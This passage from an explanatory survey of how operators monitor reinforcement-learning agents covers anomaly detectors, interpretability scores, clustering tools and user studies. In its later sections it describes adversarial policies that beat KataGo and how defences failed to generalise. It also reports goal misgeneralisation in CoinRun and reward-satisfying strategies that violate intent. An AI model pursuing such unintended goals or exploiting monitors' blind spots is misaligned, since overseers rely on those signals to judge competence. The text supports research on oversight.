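*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by the same team, applied this method to fifteen detectors on six tasks, with ten agents trained for each task. As a check, the team also scored undisturbed runs the old way, as if a disturbance had begun partway through. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM, appeared to detect the nonexistent disturbance. DEXTER did not, but the tasks did not include Pusher, and the detectors did not include DEEDEE or either of its two statistics.

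### What a learned model adds

DEEDEE needs only a record of observations and does not use the agent's networks. If two statistics of that record work as well as an ensemble, an operator might reasonably question the need to read a learned model.

One answer is that a model can check whether an outcome fits the action that led to it. Each observation may look ordinary even though the robot has just moved left after a command to move right. The comparison by Mittag and colleagues supports this answer, although not for Familiarity's kind of reading:

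| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | Steps until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Likelihood of each step, forwards and backwards | 0.958 | 11.1 |
| PEDM | Smallest prediction error | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| DEXTER | Many statistics of recent observations | 0.905 | 46.4 |
| Time-series features | A few statistics of recent observations | 0.898 | 38.9 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of the models' predictions | 0.864 | 27.1 |
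| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average observation | 0.827 | 53.1 |

Mittag and colleagues propose a detector called ACTI. It uses two models, one that predicts the next state from the current one and another that predicts in the reverse direction. The detector measures how far the balance between the two departs from its usual level at that point in a run, then averages the result over 20 steps. The backward model turned out to be unnecessary, because a version with only the forward model had about the same AUROC and raised the alarm two steps sooner.

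ACTI's advantage over DEXTER was greatest for the subtlest faults, where it scored 0.923 and DEXTER 0.780. Some of this advantage came from the averaging, which raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 on faults of medium strength. Knowing the agent's action added only 0.010.

Disagreement did worse than a few simple statistics, even though the comparison probably favours it because three of the four kinds of fault in these averages corrupt the observations, which can make the models' inputs unfamiliar. When Mittag and colleagues instead changed the lunar lander's dynamics by scaling its movements, disagreement scored 0.536, barely above chance, while PEDM scored 0.790.

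The best argument for using disagreement is that an ensemble can learn during the agent's own training, which includes its early mistakes. Hopper's ensemble did this, but these tests did not measure the benefit. The models in the table, like those in Haider and colleagues' experiments, were side models that learned from recordings of finished agents. A gridworld agent may have fallen into the pit hundreds of times before it learned to go round. Recordings of the finished agent would contain hardly any falls, so DEEDEE would treat a step into the pit as new. An ensemble trained with the agent would predict the fall with confidence because it had learned from the earlier ones. An operator who wants to know what the agent has learned about, and not just what it usually does, therefore needs a record of its training.

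Disagreement can also be measured before the agent acts, whereas prediction error can be measured only one step later. This could matter a great deal if the step is irreversible. To test whether these advantages are real, researchers would have to compare an agent's own ensemble with one trained afterwards on recordings, in states the agent met only early in training.

### Unfamiliar states that the agent handles well

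Even a perfect measure of experience would not show whether the agent needs help. In Haider and colleagues' Cartpole experiment, PEDM detected severe disturbances with an AUROC of 0.96, but the agent lost only 2% of its reward. An operator who stopped the agent in response to the alarm would have interrupted it while it was performing well. The same problem arises with PEOC, the detector based on policy entropy, when a skill carries over to a new level.

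Sometimes an agent does perform worse as its situation becomes less familiar. When Haider and colleagues gradually increased the force on Reacher's arm, the reward fell and PEDM's AUROC rose. PEDM already worked well when the loss of reward was small, so it could warn an operator before performance became unacceptable. A developer could use such an experiment to set the alarm threshold at the anomaly score where the agent's reward starts to drop. But that threshold would apply only to the disturbances tested. An agent that can withstand a strong push may fail completely when a sensor breaks, even if both disturbances produce the same score.

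### Models that agree and are all wrong

The new door in the gridworld shows how an ensemble can fail. While the wall was closed, moving up from cell B always left the agent at (2, 2), and all the models learned this from many examples. When the agent moves up after someone has opened the door, the models all still predict (2, 2), so Familiarity is 1. But the agent arrives at (2, 3), in a room it has never seen. Familiarity can fall only at the next step, when the models predict from inside the room, which would be too late to avoid a pit just behind the door.

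Adding more models would not help, because they would all learn the same outdated fact. The random, untrained network that improved Sedlmeier and colleagues' ensembles would not help either, because it increases disagreement among the models where data are scarce, and here data are plentiful.

PEDM would detect the error as soon as the agent went through the door. But prediction error can miss a new place that follows rules the models have already learned. If the models had learned the general rule that moving right increases the column by one, their predictions inside the room would be correct at every step. PEDM would then raise no further alarm, even though the agent had never been there and might not know where to go.

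Mittag and colleagues tried to cover such cases by also measuring how unusual the agent's combination of state and action was. On their four kinds of fault, this did not improve ACTI's AUROC and delayed the alarm by almost five steps.

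## How the readings are combined and shown to people

A typical run of the StarCraft II agent lasts 160 steps and has 13 scores at each step, so SRI's 1,000 recordings contain about two million scores. That is too many to read, so the SRI researchers grouped similar runs and looked for the features of the game that predicted each score.

### Grouping whole runs by their scores

Sequeira and colleagues grouped the StarCraft traces with a clustering program that received only the 13 scores and no information about who won or what had happened.

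The program first measures how different two traces are using dynamic time warping, which allows for the same event happening early in one run and late in another. This method can match one step of a trace with several consecutive steps of another, and it looks for the matching with the smallest total distance. The distance between two matched steps is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their scores.

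In the wet gridworld, the run where the agent bumps into the wall has Values of −1.00, −0.70, −0.70, −0.37 and 1.00. A run without the bump has −1.00, −0.70, −0.37 and 1.00. The program can match both −0.70 steps in the first run with the single one in the second, so the distance between the runs is 0 if only Value is compared. Time warping therefore finds runs that follow the same pattern at different speeds, but it can hide wasted steps.

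Next, hierarchical clustering starts with each trace in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. In the version SRI used, the distance between two groups is the distance between their two most different members. The analyst then has to decide how many groups to keep. SRI used the silhouette coefficient, which for each trace is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the trace's average distance from the other members of its group, and b is its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. If a is 2 and b is 5, the silhouette is 0.6. A negative value means the trace is closer to another group than to its own.

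Dividing the StarCraft traces into eight groups gave the best result, but one group held a single trace, so Sequeira and colleagues analysed the second-best division, which had seven groups. The broadest split was between runs that began with marines and runs that began with marauders. Within the marine runs, the two groups that won aircraft had clearly higher Values than the rest. The researchers conclude that the starting troops and the aircraft are both conditions that control the agent's competence.

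The descriptions of the groups support this, since the aircraft groups destroyed the command centre and neither of the two marauder groups did. But the program may have separated marines from marauders only because the scores for absent units differ from those for present ones. The policy network outputs probabilities for all four types of unit at every step, and training does little to teach it sensible orders for units it doesn't have. The runs could therefore separate by starting troops even if the agent were equally good with both. Eight of the 13 scores belong to single unit types, so the effect could be large. An analyst could test this by repeating the clustering without the scores for absent units.

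### Five groups of Breakout runs

The Breakout traces varied too much in length for time warping, so Sequeira and Gervasio instead averaged each of the six scores over each trace and clustered the averages. Averaging discards the order of events, so a run in which Value climbs steadily from −1 to 1 has the same average as one in which it falls steadily from 1 to −1.

The silhouette coefficient was highest with 14 groups, but the researchers chose five because this gave a better balance between the number of groups and their sizes.

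| Traces | Lives | Score | Steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 451 | 3.53 ± 0.75 | 12 ± 13 | 248 ± 238 | Early in the game, little progress |
| 226 | 3.72 ± 0.45 | 318 ± 29 | 2,879 ± 1,131 | Early in the game, good progress |
| 190 | 0.33 ± 0.47 | 29 ± 15 | 332 ± 181 | Late in the game, few bricks left |
| 70 | 1 ± 0 | 359 ± 0 | 740 ± 0 | Ball destroyed the wall from above |
| 63 | 2 ± 0 | 37 ± 0 | 166 ± 0 | Ball deflected on the right, life lost |

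The last two groups have no spread in score or length. One contains the 70 identical runs with high Stochasticity, and the other is apparently another sequence that the agent played 63 times. Identical runs have identical scores, so a clustering program would group them together whatever the scores measured, even if it were the average brightness of the screen. These groups are therefore not evidence that the scores capture competence, and the 1,000 traces contain fewer than 1,000 independent runs.

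The first two rows are more informative. Both groups come from early in the game, but the agent scored about 12 points in one and 318 in the other, and its average Value was higher in the higher-scoring group. This is only a modest success for the method, because Value estimates future points and should be higher in runs that earn more.

In both games, after the program had formed the groups, the researchers watched videos to work out what each one meant. It is easy to find a plausible explanation for a group this way. A stricter test would assign new runs to groups from their first few steps and check whether the group predicts how each run ends. Another would compare the groups with ones formed from different data. *CODEX* (Mathes, Inman and colleagues, 2023) did something similar with StarCraft II and the gridworld MiniGrid. It grouped behaviour by meaning, using language-processing techniques,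 and separately grouped a model's internal representations of the game. It reports that the second grouping identified the most crucial events of an episode, and that the two groupings were related.

### Explaining the scores by features of the game

Clustering shows which runs have similar scores, but not why a score is high or low at a particular moment. The StarCraft agent's input is a set of map layers, which are hard to use in an explanation. Sequeira and colleagues therefore used a program that describes each moment with 529 features, such as the number and health of the units, their movements relative to the enemy, and the orders the agent has given.

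They then trained a separate model, made of boosted decision trees, to predict each of the 13 scores from these features. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent has aircraft. Boosting adds many small trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

To find out which features matter for a prediction, the researchers used SHAP, which divides the difference between that prediction and the average prediction among the features:

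prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₅₂₉

Each φ is the SHAP value of one feature. To calculate it, SHAP reveals the features to the model one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes when it reveals the feature in question. The change depends on which features were revealed before it, so SHAP averages the change over all possible orders.

Suppose a model predicts Confidence about aircraft from only two features, with these invented numbers:

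| Features revealed | Expected Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| The agent has aircraft | 0.4 |
| Enemy marauders are close | 0.0 |
| Both | −0.2 |

If the aircraft come first, they add 0.3 and the marauders then take away 0.6. If the marauders come first, they take away 0.1 and the aircraft then take away 0.2. On average the aircraft contribute 0.05 and the marauders −0.35. Together they account for the whole fall from 0.1 to −0.2.

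Across the test data, the features with the largest SHAP values for Value were the distance to the command centre and to the enemy, the health of both forces, and whether the agent was attacking the command centre. During these attacks, predicted Value rose as the agent got closer. This is what one would expect from a network that has learned the task.

The researchers also used SHAP on single moments when a score was far outside its normal range. In one run, Confidence in giving orders to the aircraft, which is usually high, dropped suddenly at about step 85. The video shows the aircraft turning away from the command centre as the agent's forces begin to attack enemy marauders. The SHAP values pointed to the same events. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that Confidence fell because the aircraft had to help the ground troops. They suggest that an operator could tell the ground troops to avoid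 combat when the agent has aircraft, or developers could change the reward to teach the agent to do this.

### What the SHAP values explain

The SHAP values explain the fitted trees, not the agent. The agent never receives the 529 features, and the trees may predict its scores from different information than the agent uses. For example, an agent that captures an enemy starport usually gains aircraft. A tree could use the missing starport to predict high Confidence, while the policy network responds only to the aircraft.

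Cause and effect may also be reversed in the step-85 example. The features include the agent's own orders. When the policy spreads its probability over several orders, the agent is more likely to pick an unusual one, such as turning the aircraft around. The trees can then use that order to predict low Confidence, even though it resulted from the low Confidence. If so, ordering the ground troops to avoid combat might have no effect on Confidence.

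Researchers could settle this without any trees by removing the enemy marauders from the map at step 85, passing the edited map through the policy network and recalculating Confidence. If Confidence returned to its usual level, the marauders were responsible for the change.

It is also unclear how accurate the trees are on new runs. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of all time steps to the training set and the rest to the test set. Consecutive steps of a run are almost the same, and for a test step in the middle of a run, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of its two neighbours is in the training set. The trees can therefore do well on the test by memorising the training runs. Testing on whole runs kept out of training would avoid this.

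There is also less data than the papers suggest. They report about 1.3 million training steps, but 1,000 traces averaging 160 steps contain only 160,000. The real number is probably about 130,000.

Even on this easy test, the trees predicted Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity so poorly that the researchers left both out of the analysis. They point out that these two scores depend on several steps, but the features describe only one.

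### Clustering single moments with ARLIN

The SRI method groups whole runs, so a short but fatal mistake can go unnoticed in a run that otherwise looks normal. *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues, 2023) describes ARLIN, an open-source toolkit that groups individual steps instead. ARLIN comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Like SRI's program, it runs a trained agent and records the networks' outputs at each step. It then clusters the steps and calculates the average confidence, expected return and reward for each cluster.

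ARLIN's confidence is the probability of the most likely action. If an agent gives its four actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, ARLIN's confidence is 0.7. It is 0.5 if the agent splits the probability evenly between two actions. SRI's formula ranks these two cases in the opposite order.

Tapley and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit on a publicly available agent for LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. They first interpreted each cluster from its averages, then looked at images from it.

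| Averages for the cluster | Interpretation | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence, low reward, expected return near 0 | Late correction | The craft moves left to get between the flags |
| Low expected return, low reward at the end | Expected failure | The craft hits the ground hard and crashes |
| High expected return, low reward at the end | Unexpected failure | The craft drifts off the screen |

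An alarm based on the value estimate could have warned an operator about the crash, but not about the drift off the screen, because the estimate stayed high then. To fix the drift, a developer would need to correct both the agent's behaviour and its value estimates for that situation.

The images agreed with all three interpretations. However, the demonstration covers only three clusters of one agent, and Tapley and colleagues do not report how often such interpretations are wrong. They also acknowledge that an average can have several meanings. Low confidence may come from too little training, a difficult situation, or a situation where the action has no consequence. High confidence may mean that a situation is easy or that it is very important. As in Breakout, a low expected return may only mean that the run is nearly over.

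ARLIN also draws a graph of the clusters. Each arrow shows a move the agent made from one cluster to another and is labelled with the action it took. In the gridworld, an arrow labelled "down" would lead from cell B to the pit. An analyst can use the graph to trace which actions lead to failure. The idea for the graph comes from earlier work that Saulières describes, in which researchers clustered the internal states of a Deep Q-Network and treated the clusters as the states of a simpler decision process.

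Such a graph can show paths that the agent never took. Suppose some runs go from cluster A through X to success, and others go from B through X to failure. The graph then contains a path from A through X to failure, although no run followed it. Whether that path is possible depends on whether the moments in X are really alike.

*xSRL* (2024) labels the parts of a similar graph with two estimates, one for success at the task and one for risk. In one example, it builds one graph from 500 episodes of an agent's normal behaviour and another from episodes in which an adversarial policy replaces some of the agent's actions. A user compares the two graphs to find where the agent is vulnerable. Replacing actions is more like editing a network's activations than probing them, because it deliberately changes what the agent does.

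### The Frogger study

People still have to interpret these clusters and graphs correctly. SRI built a viewer for its deep framework that lets people watch replays, choose a dimension and sort the runs by their average score. But neither the 2022 nor the 2023 paper includes a test of whether the viewer helps anyone. SRI's main evidence about people comes from the earlier Frogger experiment, whose agents used learned tables of Q-values instead of deep networks.

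In Frogger, the player guides frogs across a road and then over a river on floating logs to reach lily pads. The player completes a level by getting two frogs onto lily pads, and the cars and logs then speed up. The player has three lives and at most 100 moves per level. Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents with different strengths and tested each on 2,000 games.

| Agent | How it differs | Average level | Lives lost per game | Most common cause |
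|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | Sees cars at a moderate distance | 4.6 | 1.7 | River (69%) |
| High-vision | Sees cars from far away | 2.0 | 2.2 | Too many moves (70%) |
| Fear-water | Penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river | 1.0 | 3.0 | Cars (60%) |

The usual penalty for a death was 200, and reaching a lily pad earned 5,000. The high-vision agent waited so long for distant cars that it often ran out of moves. The fear-water agent avoided the river, so it never reached a lily pad. It also began training with lower estimates than the other two, which gave it less reason to explore.

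The program then selected six kinds of moment from each agent's games and turned them into short videos. Frequent and infrequent moments are states the agent visited often or rarely. A moment is certain if the agent nearly always took the same action in it, and uncertain if the agent took many different actions. A value maximum is a state worth at least as much as any state that could follow it, and a value minimum is a state worth no more than any that could follow it.

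Sequeira and Gervasio made eleven kinds of summary. Six showed four clips of one kind of moment, and three showed two clips from each end of a scale, such as frequent and infrequent. Another showed a clip of each of the six kinds. The last showed one longer sequence, from a value minimum to a maximum. Most clips lasted about five seconds, and the researchers hid the score, level and remaining lives.

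The researchers recruited 82 people through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk and paid them $7.50 each. They excluded five who correctly answered at most two of five questions about the rules or finished in under six minutes, which left 77. Each person saw six of the eleven kinds of summary, chosen at random, and for each kind watched all three agents side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" so people would think they were watching humans.

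After each set of videos, participants marked the regions where each player spent the most time and those where it needed practice. They also rated, from 1 to 5, whether the player could reach advanced levels, whether it needed help, and how confident they were in their answers.

### How close the viewers came

To score the answers about regions, the researchers converted them into a probability distribution and compared it with the agent's real record. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones with nothing in common:

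JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

H is the entropy in bits, and M is the average of the two distributions. Suppose viewers thought an agent spent all its time on the road, but it spent half there and half on the river. M is then 0.75 and 0.25, with an entropy of 0.81. The entropies of P and Q are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

They used the same measure to check whether people had judged the three agents correctly relative to one another. The first two columns of this table are averages over the three agents, and lower numbers are better in every column.

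| Summary | Time in regions | Need for practice | Relative level | Relative need for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value maxima | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Value minima | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
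| Certain and uncertain | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each kind | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

No summary was best for every question or every agent. Value minima, for example, gave people an almost perfect idea of where the fear-water agent spent its time (0.03) but a poor idea of where the optimized agent did (0.45). Clips of bad moments also made people underestimate the optimized agent.

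People who saw both frequent and infrequent moments were good at judging the agents' relative levels and which agents needed help, and they were the best at identifying where the agents needed practice. People who saw only frequent moments judged the relative levels almost perfectly but misjudged which agents needed help, while people who saw only infrequent moments made the opposite mistake. These results support SRI's later interest in Familiarity, the score that replaced visit counts, though it may not select equally helpful clips.

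Viewers were least confident after seeing one clip of each kind and most confident after the single sequence. The researchers suspect the variety of clips confused people. Confidence differed significantly between these two summaries, but the kind of summary had no significant effect on confidence overall. Viewers' answers about where the agents spent their time were second best after one clip of each kind, so low confidence did not always mean they were wrong.

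### Why the fear-water agent was hard to judge

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no summary adequately portrayed the fear-water agent. Viewers thought it needed practice equally everywhere, although its real difficulty was jumping onto the logs. Their ratings of this agent hardly varied with the kind of summary, probably because the agent behaved much the same in every clip.

However, two of the measures make the viewers look worse than they were. The measure for practice counts deaths in each region. The fear-water agent never died in the river because it never jumped in, so a viewer who correctly said it needed practice there would have increased the divergence.

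The other measure treats the ratings for each agent and its actual results as two bell curves and calculates the Hellinger distance between them, which runs from 0 to 1. For this agent, the distance was 0.98 or 0.99 with every summary. But the agent reached level 1 and lost all three lives in every game, so its results have no spread. The distance between a curve with almost no width and an ordinary one is close to 1 even if both have the same centre. Since viewers' ratings always vary somewhat, no summary could have scored well on this measure for this agent.

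The comparison between agents is fairer. Seven of the eleven summaries had a divergence of 0.06 or less on the relative need for help, so many viewers probably saw that the fear-water agent needed help most. They missed the reason, because a video of a frog waiting beside a river doesn't show that the designer set a penalty of 10,000 for falling in.

The side-by-side videos may have helped people rank the agents, but an operator supervising a single agent has no other agent to compare it with. The study also didn't include randomly chosen clips, so it can't show whether the clips the program selected were better than random ones.

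### Choosing between Pacman agents

The study by Amir and Amir did include random clips. They tested their HIGHLIGHTS program, which selects moments by the Q-gap, on three Pacman agents. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. They calculated their Q-values as a weighted sum of seven features, so they too had no deep networks.

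Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which agent should play for them, earning a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. Each summary had five clips: the most important moments from 50 games (HIGHLIGHTS), random moments, or the first moments the agent encountered.

The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the first clips. If 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, for instance, 78% would do so with HIGHLIGHTS. The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest comparison. The best agent seemed to take more risks at the start of the game, and several people expected it to lose.

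Important moments are often similar, so Amir and Amir also wrote a version that favours variety and tested it on another 48 people. In the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with the varied clips as with the original ones. For example, the varied clips showed the weakest agent being caught and the middle one eating ghosts.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clearly improved their choices between the middle and the best agent, but people were no more confident than when they watched random clips. Amir and Amir suggest that people who watch a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

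HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own Q-values to select moments. Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent's Q-values may not identify the moments a person would consider important. People's preference for HIGHLIGHTS over random clips was statistically significant only for the best of the three agents, perhaps partly because the other two had less accurate Q-values.

### What people miss in Pong

Huang and colleagues tested whether people notice such gaps. Their critical states are those where the choice of action matters most. In Pong, these occur when the ball has almost reached the agent's paddle. For their first experiment, they made up sets of critical states by hand, with at most one error in each set, and presented them as those of a trained agent.

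The 72 participants were divided into six groups. One group saw a correct set, one saw a set in which the agent made the wrong move, one saw a set that left out an important state, and two saw sets that included an unimportant state. The sixth group was told only that the agent won 95% of its games. Beforehand, all participants had judged which of six situations were critical. Afterward, they looked at the same six again and decided whether to take control in each.

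People who had seen a wrong move trusted the agent much less. A missing state did not significantly reduce trust, although it meant that the agent might not react to balls from one direction. Participants who saw sets with a missing or an unnecessary state took control somewhat more often, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11). Viewers can see a mistake in a clip, but they notice a missing state only if they think of it themselves. This is a serious weakness for any summary that relies on the agent's own estimates, because the dangers the agent has failed to learn are the ones most likely to be missing from it.

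People also intervened when they didn't need to. Almost half of those who had seen the agent act correctly in a critical state still took control in a similar one. Huang and colleagues' main experiment used two real policies, one trained for much longer than the other. According to Sequeira and Gervasio's 2020 summary, seeing each policy's critical states helped people trust it appropriately.

In all three studies, people saw situations from the game but not the scores. The results therefore support using scores to select what a person watches, but provide little evidence about whether an operator could make good use of a live display of Confidence or Familiarity.

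An experiment with the StarCraft agent could test this. One group of operators would watch runs without scores, and another would see live scores beside the video. Partway through each run, both groups would predict whether the agent would win. The agent wins only 36% of its runs, so always predicting failure would be right 64% of the time, and the scores would have to help people do better than that. A third group would see scores from a different run. If their trust in the agent rose as much as it did among people who saw the real scores, the display would be raising trust without informing operators about the run.

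## Whether the readings show competence

Suppose an operator sees high Value, Confidence and Familiarity scores and lets the agent carry on unsupervised. That decision rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Each score measures what its name suggests.
2. The networks' estimates behind the scores are accurate.
3. The estimates stay accurate in conditions the agent did not meet in training.
4. The reward the agent learned from matches the task people want done.

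If all four hold, an agent's estimate of its return is a sound forecast of how well it will do the task. Otherwise, the agent can have good scores and still fail.

Sequeira and Gervasio do not state this argument, and part of their proposal does not need it. They describe the dimensions as targets of curiosity, whose values might lead a person to investigate an agent further, and an odd score can be worth investigating whatever caused it. But they also make a stronger claim when they treat distinct patterns in the scores as a sign that an agent has reached some level of competence. A distinct pattern can also come from consistent failure, since their Breakout agent lost a life in exactly the same way in 63 traces.

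### Misleading names and inaccurate estimates

Several of SRI's scores don't measure what their names suggest. The Hopper agent was the most reliable of the three but had the lowest Confidence score, and Breakout's Stochasticity score was highest in seventy identical runs.

The best defence of these scores is that a badly named score can still be useful. If an agent's Confidence usually dropped before it failed, the drop would be a useful warning even if the formula measured nothing that a person would call confidence. But somebody would first have to record enough failures to find out what the score correlates with, and the evidence of competence would then come from those records.

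Similarly, inaccurate estimates can still show an operator which situations are worse than others, but not whether even the best one is good enough. Value networks often overestimate returns, but an error of the same size everywhere doesn't change the order of the situations. An agent that wins 5% of its runs from one starting position and 1% from another could rank the two perfectly, even though it almost always loses from both.

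### KataGo's win estimates in games it lost

The board game Go is an unusually clean test of whether accurate estimates stay accurate in new conditions. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its network has a policy output, which proposes moves, and a value output, which estimates the probability of winning. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and its developers train the value output on whether the program went on to win. The output therefore does measure the probability of winning, and the goal in training is the same as the goal of the game. In ordinary play, the estimates are accurate enough for KataGo to play far better than any human.

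In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Their first adversary got KataGo to end games too early. After they blocked this with a hand-written rule, they trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

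The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one step of the program's search through possible continuations. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

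For most of each of these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games it fluctuated widely before settling on a predicted loss.

Wang and colleagues measured the error of these forecasts with cross-entropy, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecast assigned to the actual result. A 50% forecast has an error of 0.69, and a 99% forecast of a win has an error of 4.61 if the game is lost. In the games KataGo lost, its average error stayed well above its level in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. An operator who relied on the win estimate would usually have had no warning until it was too late to save the stones.

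One objection is that the adversary deliberately searched for a weakness, and that an agent without an opponent would rarely meet such positions. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness. This suggests that the estimates are usually reliable in ordinary games, but it also means that a serious fault went undetected through years of public use.

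A person can also carry out the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

More search helped somewhat by making KataGo's evaluations of the decisive positions more accurate. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. A few channels in the 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions, while the layer before showed little difference. A probe on those channels might detect the danger even while the win estimate stays high, but the researchers knew what to look for only because the adversary had already exposed the weakness.

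### Three attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo and against two defences of their own.

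| Defence | New adversary's win rate | KataGo-style program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on attack positions | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on further attack positions | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All four adversaries used a ring of stones, though they varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. To a human player these variations are minor and about equally easy to defend against, but the defended networks did not generalise from one to the next. The transformer misjudged ring positions even on boards of 11 by 11 points, much smaller than the standard 19 by 19. Another adversary used an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games against the December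 2023 version at 512 visits.

The defences did make attacks take more compute. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding it. Developers can therefore correct an agent's estimates for failures they know about, but the old estimates remain for failures nobody has found yet.

### Good estimates of the wrong goal

An agent can also predict its reward correctly in familiar conditions even though pursuing that reward leads it away from the task. For example, SRI's fear-water agent for Frogger learned to stay out of the river, so it never completed a level.

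We might expect such an agent to look confident and experienced. Sequeira and Gervasio counted several kinds of situation for each of their three Frogger agents, and the results are less simple:

| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations with a nearly certain choice of action | 33 | 10 | 2 |
| Rarely visited situations | 8 | 20 | 35 |
| Average error in predicted value | 270 | 196 | 30 |
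| Learned goals that contradict the designers' goals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

An operator would have had some warning from the first two rows, since the fear-water agent was the least certain and had the largest number of unfamiliar situations. But these counts cover training as well as testing. The agent was certain about how to avoid cars but very uncertain on the logs, and after training it stayed out of the river, so an operator who watched only the trained agent would probably have seen much less uncertainty.

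The third row would mislead a reader about competence, because the agent that never completed a level had by far the smallest errors in its value estimates. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the other two agents' large errors to extreme situations in training, where the right action brought a very high reward and the wrong one a very low reward. The agent with the smallest errors avoided everything difficult, so it had less to get wrong.

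Only the last row shows the actual problem. For each agent, the program treated the value maxima as learned goals and compared them with the designers' goal of having a lily pad directly ahead. None of the fear-water agent's three learned goals matched it. The situation it valued most had water ahead, a car behind and the edge of the screen on its left. The check works because it uses information from outside the agent about what the designers wanted.

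In other cases the reward is correct but the agent still learns the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the best-known example, in which agents played the platform game CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level, so running to the end and collecting the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles skilfully but no longer pursuing the intended goal. The agent's critic also valued the wall at the end of the level above the coin.

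The reward in CoinRun matches the intended task, but the training levels didn't determine whether the agent would learn to reach the coin or the wall. An agent running towards the wall could have a clear preference among its actions and a rising value estimate, and the obstacles around it would all be familiar. Comparing learned goals with intended ones would not help on the training levels either, because the most valuable situation there contains both the wall and the coin. Developers would need levels in which the two are apart, and they would have to suspect the confusion in advance to build them.

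Unusual behaviour is not a reliable sign of a wrong goal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes from reinforcement learning, points out that rewarding whatever earns high returns can produce a real discovery, such as the Go program AlphaGo's "Move 37", which went against centuries of conventional play. It can also produce a strategy that satisfies the reward as written but violates its intent. An agent could have a high value estimate in either case.

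### Predictors trained on success and failure

The main reply to these objections is that engineers can train a predictor on the signals instead of interpreting them directly. They record many runs, label each one as a success or a failure by the standards of the intended task, and train the predictor to forecast the label from the agent's signals. The names of the signals don't matter, and neither do errors in the agent's estimates, as long as the errors follow a pattern that the predictor can learn. A wrong reward isn't a problem either, because people decide what counts as success. For example, a predictor trained on the fear-water agent's games would quickly learn that this agent always fails to complete a level.

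Predictors trained on outcomes can still be wrong in new conditions. KataGo's value output is a predictor trained on wins and losses, and it gave KataGo a 99% chance of winning in games that KataGo went on to lose. A predictor trained on ordinary CoinRun levels would similarly learn that agents that run confidently to the right usually get the coin, and it would keep forecasting success after somebody moved the coin.

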